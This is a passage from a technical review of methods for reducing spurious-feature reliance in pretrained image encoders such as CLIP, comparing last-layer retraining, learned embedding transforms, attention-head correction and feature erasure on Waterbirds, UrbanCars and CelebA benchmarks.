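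Fitting a new classifier on biased data does not reliably help. On Waterbirds, a trained two-layer classifier lowered worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 35.2% for the smallest CLIP model but raised it from 44.5% to 62.5% for the middle-sized one.

Changing only the text embeddings amounts to changing the last layer. One method that does this, SEMᵢ, suppresses the parts of the text embeddings that respond to many topics rather than specifically to the class. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* reports that SEMᵢ raised CLIP's accuracy from 0% to 61.3% on UrbanCars pictures where both cues mislead. The image embeddings stayed the same, so most of that failure came from the text embeddings.

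### Reshaping frozen embeddings

The same paper measured how strongly the background affects CLIP's image embeddings, using *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For pairs of UrbanCars pictures with the same type of car and background, the average similarity was 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the type of car lowered it to 0.584. The background therefore moves the embedding almost as far as the type of car does.

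This makes it possible to find minority examples without group labels. Two very similar pictures from different classes probably share a spurious feature, in which case one follows the correlation and the other breaks it. At λ = 0.95, only 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 9.5% of all pairs from different classes share a background, and 9.5% share the type of object beside the car. About 18% share at least one of the two, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs out of 16 million.

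The method learns a matrix W that transforms every embedding. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of two embeddings after the transformation, P the set of very similar pairs from different classes, and Q a set of dissimilar pairs from the same class. The loss is

average over P of max(0, sᵢⱼ − m_push) + average over Q of max(0, m_pull − sᵢⱼ)

The first part pushes the pairs in P apart until their similarity falls to m_push. The second pulls the pairs in Q together until their similarity reaches m_pull. Both parts are necessary, since accuracy on examples where both cues mislead was 83.9% with both parts, 48.4% with only the first and 6.5% with only the second. After learning W, the method fits an ordinary linear classifier to the biased training set. It needs class labels and a validation set for choosing the thresholds and margins.

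On UrbanCars, accuracy on images where both cues mislead rose from 38.7% to 81.2%. The comparison classifier was trained on the same biased data with balanced class weights. The paper does not test a last layer fitted on group-balanced data, which is the most important comparison here.

As with the linear autoencoder, a linear classifier on top of a linear map is equivalent to another last layer on the original embeddings. The method also scales the transformed embeddings to length 1, but this matters only through the classifier's constant term. So nearly all of the 42-point gain could have come from changing only the last-layer weights. The method's main contribution is finding those weights without group labels.

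The gain also depends on the encoder. In single runs, the method raised accuracy where both cues mislead from 38.7% to 83.9% for CLIP, from 62.9% to 87.1% for SigLIP, another image-and-text network, and from 80.6% to 83.9% for DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Uncorrected DINOv3 was therefore almost as accurate as corrected CLIP. On Waterbirds, the method raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with an older ImageNet encoder and a last layer fitted on balanced data, but they used group labels.

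### Correcting single attention heads

Yeo and colleagues change CLIP internally in a way that no last layer could reproduce. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, whose output is a sum of contributions from its layers. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel and gather information from different parts of the picture. Because the final score is linear in this sum, one can calculate each head's contribution to the score.

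Suppose one head contributes c and another contributes 2s. The last layer receives only their sum, c + 2s, which no weight could fix in the toy example. Removing the second head's contribution leaves c.

The method, *Locate-Then-Correct*, has four steps:

1. For each validation image from a minority group, find the head that contributes most to the difference between the two classes' scores.
2. Compare the images that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. Treat heads that are more prominent in the errors as spurious, and heads that are more prominent in the correct answers as core.
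3. Replace the output of each spurious head with its average over the dataset, so that it no longer varies with the picture.
4. Ask a language model for visual differences between the classes, encode them as text directions, and double the part of each core head's output that lies along those directions.

The method trains no weights, but locating the heads requires class and group labels for the validation set. A version that uses group labels predicted by CLIP did about as well on the two larger networks and 11.5 points worse on the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the three sizes.

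| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Spurious heads silenced | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Core heads amplified | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both corrections | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both corrections, random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Trained classifier | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Trained classifier, both corrections | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

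The failure with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters. Amplifying core heads also helped more than silencing spurious ones.

The last two rows come closest to the right test. Both use a two-layer classifier trained with Just Train Twice, which gave likely minority examples about 100 times the usual weight. The corrections added 3.4 to 14.1 points, so they do more than make up for poor text weights. But that classifier was trained on the biased training set. Yeo and colleagues do not compare the method with a last layer fitted on balanced held-out data. Such a layer might have closed more of the gap.

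The method also worked well for the occupations, where it reduced the largest gaps between the sexes from 74 points to 10 in the smallest network. It raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points on photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, where CLIP had to choose among 1,000 classes.

### Can erasing a spurious feature erase the core feature?

The main objection to changing the encoder is that removing a spurious feature can damage the core feature, since the two may share directions. The damage can occur even when the encoder represents them in separate directions, because the biased data give a misleading estimate of the spurious direction.

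When the encoder outputs (c, s) and λ = 0.95, the average feature vector is (0.9, 1) for pictures with water and (−0.9, −1) for pictures with land, because most birds on water are waterbirds. Deleting the direction between these averages leaves only a multiple of c − 0.9s. This removes most of the bird feature along with the background. For a bird on its usual background, c − 0.9s has a size of only 0.1, so a little noise is enough to reverse the answer.

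*BiasFlow* runs this kind of test on CelebA, using a version of its penalty that reduces variation along the direction between the average man and the average woman. In a single run, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.6% to 38.3%. The last layer had been retrained, so the damage was in the encoder.

Removing spurious directions from embeddings can make a classifier worse, even when the spurious features are described correctly. PRISM removes directions that a language model's descriptions identify as spurious. On UrbanCars embeddings, a linear classifier scored 38.7% on images where both spurious cues mislead, but 3.2% after PRISM. When the researchers supplied descriptions of the true spurious features, it scored 17.7%. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* suggests that removing several directions also removes information about the class. The text directions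 for the two cues also overlap (cosine 0.58), so removing one may leave part of the other behind.

One option is to estimate the spurious direction within each class. In the example, waterbirds average (1, 1) on water and (1, −1) on land. The difference is (0, 2), which has no bird component. The main *BiasFlow* penalty uses such differences, and in the same single-run comparison it raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 81.1%. Estimating the direction this way requires group labels and enough minority examples for reliable averages.

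Another approach is to strengthen or preserve the core feature and leave the spurious one in place. Freeze then Train preserves the core feature by protecting pretrained features, while amplifying heads in CLIP strengthens it directly. Neither method requires the two features to be cleanly separated, but a last layer fitted on biased data could still use the spurious one.

Yeo and colleagues also found that the association between two features can be represented separately from the features themselves. In the smallest CLIP, one head mainly represented the background, while another associated the background with the type of bird. Silencing the second head reduced CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds much less than silencing the first. For sex and occupation, however, the same heads represented both the feature and the association, so the two cannot always be separated.

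Erasure may be unnecessary when everyone will use the same trusted last layer, because that layer can give the spurious feature little or no weight. The case for erasure is stronger when other people will fit their own last layers to a shared encoder, but they may also need more of the information that erasure removes. In *BiasFlow*, the penalty on sex reduced the accuracy with which lipstick could be read from one CelebA encoder, from 87.6% to 59.4%, and black hair, from 83.0% to 73.1%. When new last layers were fitted to biased data for a new task, recognising smiles, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for the group DRO encoder but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% for the Just Train Twice encoder.
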